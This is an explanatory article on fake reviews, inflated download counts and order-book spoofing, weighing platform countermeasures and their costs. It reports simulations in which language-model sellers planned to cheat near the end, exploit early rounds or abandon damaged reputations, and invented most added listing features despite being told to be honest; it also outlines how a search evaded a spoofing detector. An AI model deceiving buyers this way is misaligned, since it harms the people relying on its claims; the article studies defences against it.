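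Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. But the change is very small, and customers with genuine complaints may also have used the new models to write them. Trustpilot also removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and if it catches false praise more easily than false complaints, the remaining fakes will be mostly negative.

Software registries can limit how often one person adds to a download count. A script could give Jamieson O'Reilly's skill more than 4,000 downloads because the registry counted repeated downloads. If it had counted one download per internet address per day, he would have needed 4,000 addresses, or 100 addresses for 40 days. This limit would slightly undercount honest users, since a whole office may share an address.

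An identity check at sign-up makes each Sybil account more expensive. It also requires honest users to hand over personal information, and some will leave instead. It doesn't stop real people from selling their reviews.

A platform can also delay publishing its counts, which gives it time to remove fakes before followers see them. In a setting like the song market, a delay would stop the first few choices from immediately influencing the next ones. But followers would know less about new products, and good ones would take longer to gain recognition.

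### Spotting fake reviews from their text

Readers can't reliably spot fake reviews from the text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 people judged 50 product reviews. Half came from Amazon, and ChatGPT wrote the other half, with instructions to vary their length and include slang and spelling mistakes. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seven language models, now old, scored between 36% and 50%. They identified only 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people, because they labeled almost every review real.

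Programs built for detection can do much better. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (Anshuman, Balaji and Chaurasia, 2025) reports 95.4% accuracy on a public collection of original and computer-generated reviews. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), two commercial detectors identified 98.3% and 95.8% of fully AI-written reviews of research papers, but all the detectors tested had trouble with human-written reviews that AI had polished. Product reviews also give detectors less text to examine than peer reviews do, averaging only 33 words on Trustpilot.

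Recognizing machine-written text is also different from recognizing a lie, because an honest customer may ask a model to improve a review, and a paid reviewer may invent an experience without using AI. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 97 datasets and found that programs distinguish true from deceptive statements with 74.4% accuracy. Language models were no more accurate than older methods. About 42% of the research reports it covered used fake reviews.

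Suppose that 6% of reviews are fake and a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of both fake and genuine reviews. Only 16% of the reviews it flagged would be fake, so deleting them all would remove about five genuine reviews for every fake one. Platforms have better evidence than a review's text, such as payment records and coordinated activity between accounts. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase.

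### Reputation rules for sellers that use language models

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o controlled both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality item as a good one. Buyers discovered the quality only after paying, then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

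Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer reduce its sales. About 63% intended to abandon a damaged reputation and return under a new identity, and 43% intended to exploit the first rounds, before any ratings appeared. Stated plans are weaker evidence than actions, because the questions may have suggested some of the plans. Still, the plans to exploit the first rounds show that delaying ratings carries a risk.

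In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit of $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge a share c of false claims, a cheating seller earns an average of

6 − 8c

dollars per item. Honesty pays better once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. With deposits available, sales of falsely described items fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Both sellers and buyers were better off.

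The size of this benefit depends heavily on the setup. When Lei and colleagues added messages between sellers about a price war, false sales averaged 9.8 without deposits and 8.0 with them, which was not a clear difference over five runs. Still, a deposit gives followers evidence that doesn't depend on other buyers' behavior, so a seller can't strengthen it with fake purchases or reviews.

Deposits work only if someone can check the claim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, design a penalty for a platform that sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Even when told to be honest, their language-model sellers made up 63% to 80% of the features they added to product listings under competitive pressure. After each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

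penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty and D is the complaint rate. The allowance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The term λr makes the penalty larger for well-regarded sellers, because buyers are less likely to question their claims.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty simply proportional to complaints. Dishonest sellers lost sales, which protected buyers, but the penalty alone barely changed how much they lied. They became much more honest only when their software also reminded them, after a drop in reputation, to reconsider what they had changed. A platform can't expect dishonest sellers to install such a reminder.

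The allowance also offers little protection against fake complaints. In this simulation, an honest seller with 1,000 customers would receive about 50 mistaken complaints, and the allowance covers 75. A competitor could push the seller over the limit with about 30 fake complaints. Yang and colleagues tested random errors and sellers that tried to exploit the allowance, but not complaints from competitors.

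### Why manipulators can evade detection

A platform can only penalize manipulation it recognizes. An order book doesn't show intent, and honest traders cancel orders so often that spoofers can hide among them, as Williams and Skrzypacz describe.

A detector can look for a more specific pattern, such as large orders that disappear soon after the same account trades on the other side. But anyone who knows the rule can search for a way around it. Nandi and colleagues began with a scheme of six fake orders that triggered an alarm in all 100 test sessions. A search that tried only 80 schemes then found one that kept 81% of the benefit and triggered no alarms. It canceled a fake order near the best price before placing another farther away, so the fake order left at the time of the real trade was too far from that price for the rule to count. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused all 240 requests to design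 such a scheme, but the search didn't need a language model.

Evading detection can reduce the benefit of manipulation. Schemes of this kind set off alarms in 16 to 23 of 30 periods when replayed on real price movements. Searching for new schemes on real prices reduced this to three or four periods, but the new schemes lost about 70% of the benefit under the strongest assumed price response.

A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 sessions of the evasive schemes. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker and none of the 400 by four other honest programs, an overall false-alarm rate of 3%. If 1% of sessions in a market were manipulative, about three-quarters of the detector's alarms would be false. The schemes used to train and test the detector were also of the same general kind, and all used market orders for their real trades. A manipulator could remove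 that clue by using limit orders.

In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) automated the evasion of detectors by generating manipulative order streams that resemble a market maker's. Detectors can train on these examples, but manipulators can then train against the improved detectors. Keeping a detector secret only slows manipulators down, because they learn from which accounts get caught. Hidden price levels and size caps avoid this problem because they apply to every order, without anyone having to judge whether it is honest.

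A lack of alarms can also mislead. One of Nandi and colleagues' rules sounds an alarm when an account's combined fake orders reach three times the reference depth. If those orders are capped at twice that depth, the alarm can never sound, however much manipulation remains.

### Who pays for each measure

| Measure | Manipulator | Honest participants | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden best prices | Must place fake orders farther back or risk probing | May trade at worse prices in volatile markets | Sees less of the order book |
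| Cancellation fee | Pays for each fake order | Market makers pay for routine cancellations | May face higher trading costs |
| Cap on displayed orders | Can display less | Large market makers may lose volume | Little direct cost |
| Verified purchases | Pays the commission, or the full price when attacking a competitor | Customers without proof of purchase don't count | Has fewer reviews to learn from |
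| Rate limits and identity checks | Needs more accounts or more expensive ones | Give up some privacy and convenience | Little direct cost |
| Delayed counts | Waits longer and risks removal | Good new products wait for recognition | Gets older information |
| Detection from text | Must rewrite or hire people | Lose some genuine reviews | Loses the information in those reviews |
| Deposits on claims | Loses the deposit after a successful challenge | Have money tied up | May pay to challenge a claim |
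| Complaint-based penalties | Loses sales | Are exposed to staged complaints | Little direct cost |

Cancellation fees put too much of the cost on honest market makers, who cancel many orders. Deposits distribute the cost much better because honest sellers get their money back, but they are hard to apply to trades or downloads, which make no explicit claim that anyone could check. For order books, hiding one or two price levels or applying a loose size cap seems more promising than a fee. However, most of the evidence comes from simulations, and either measure can hurt honest traders in markets that don't suit it.
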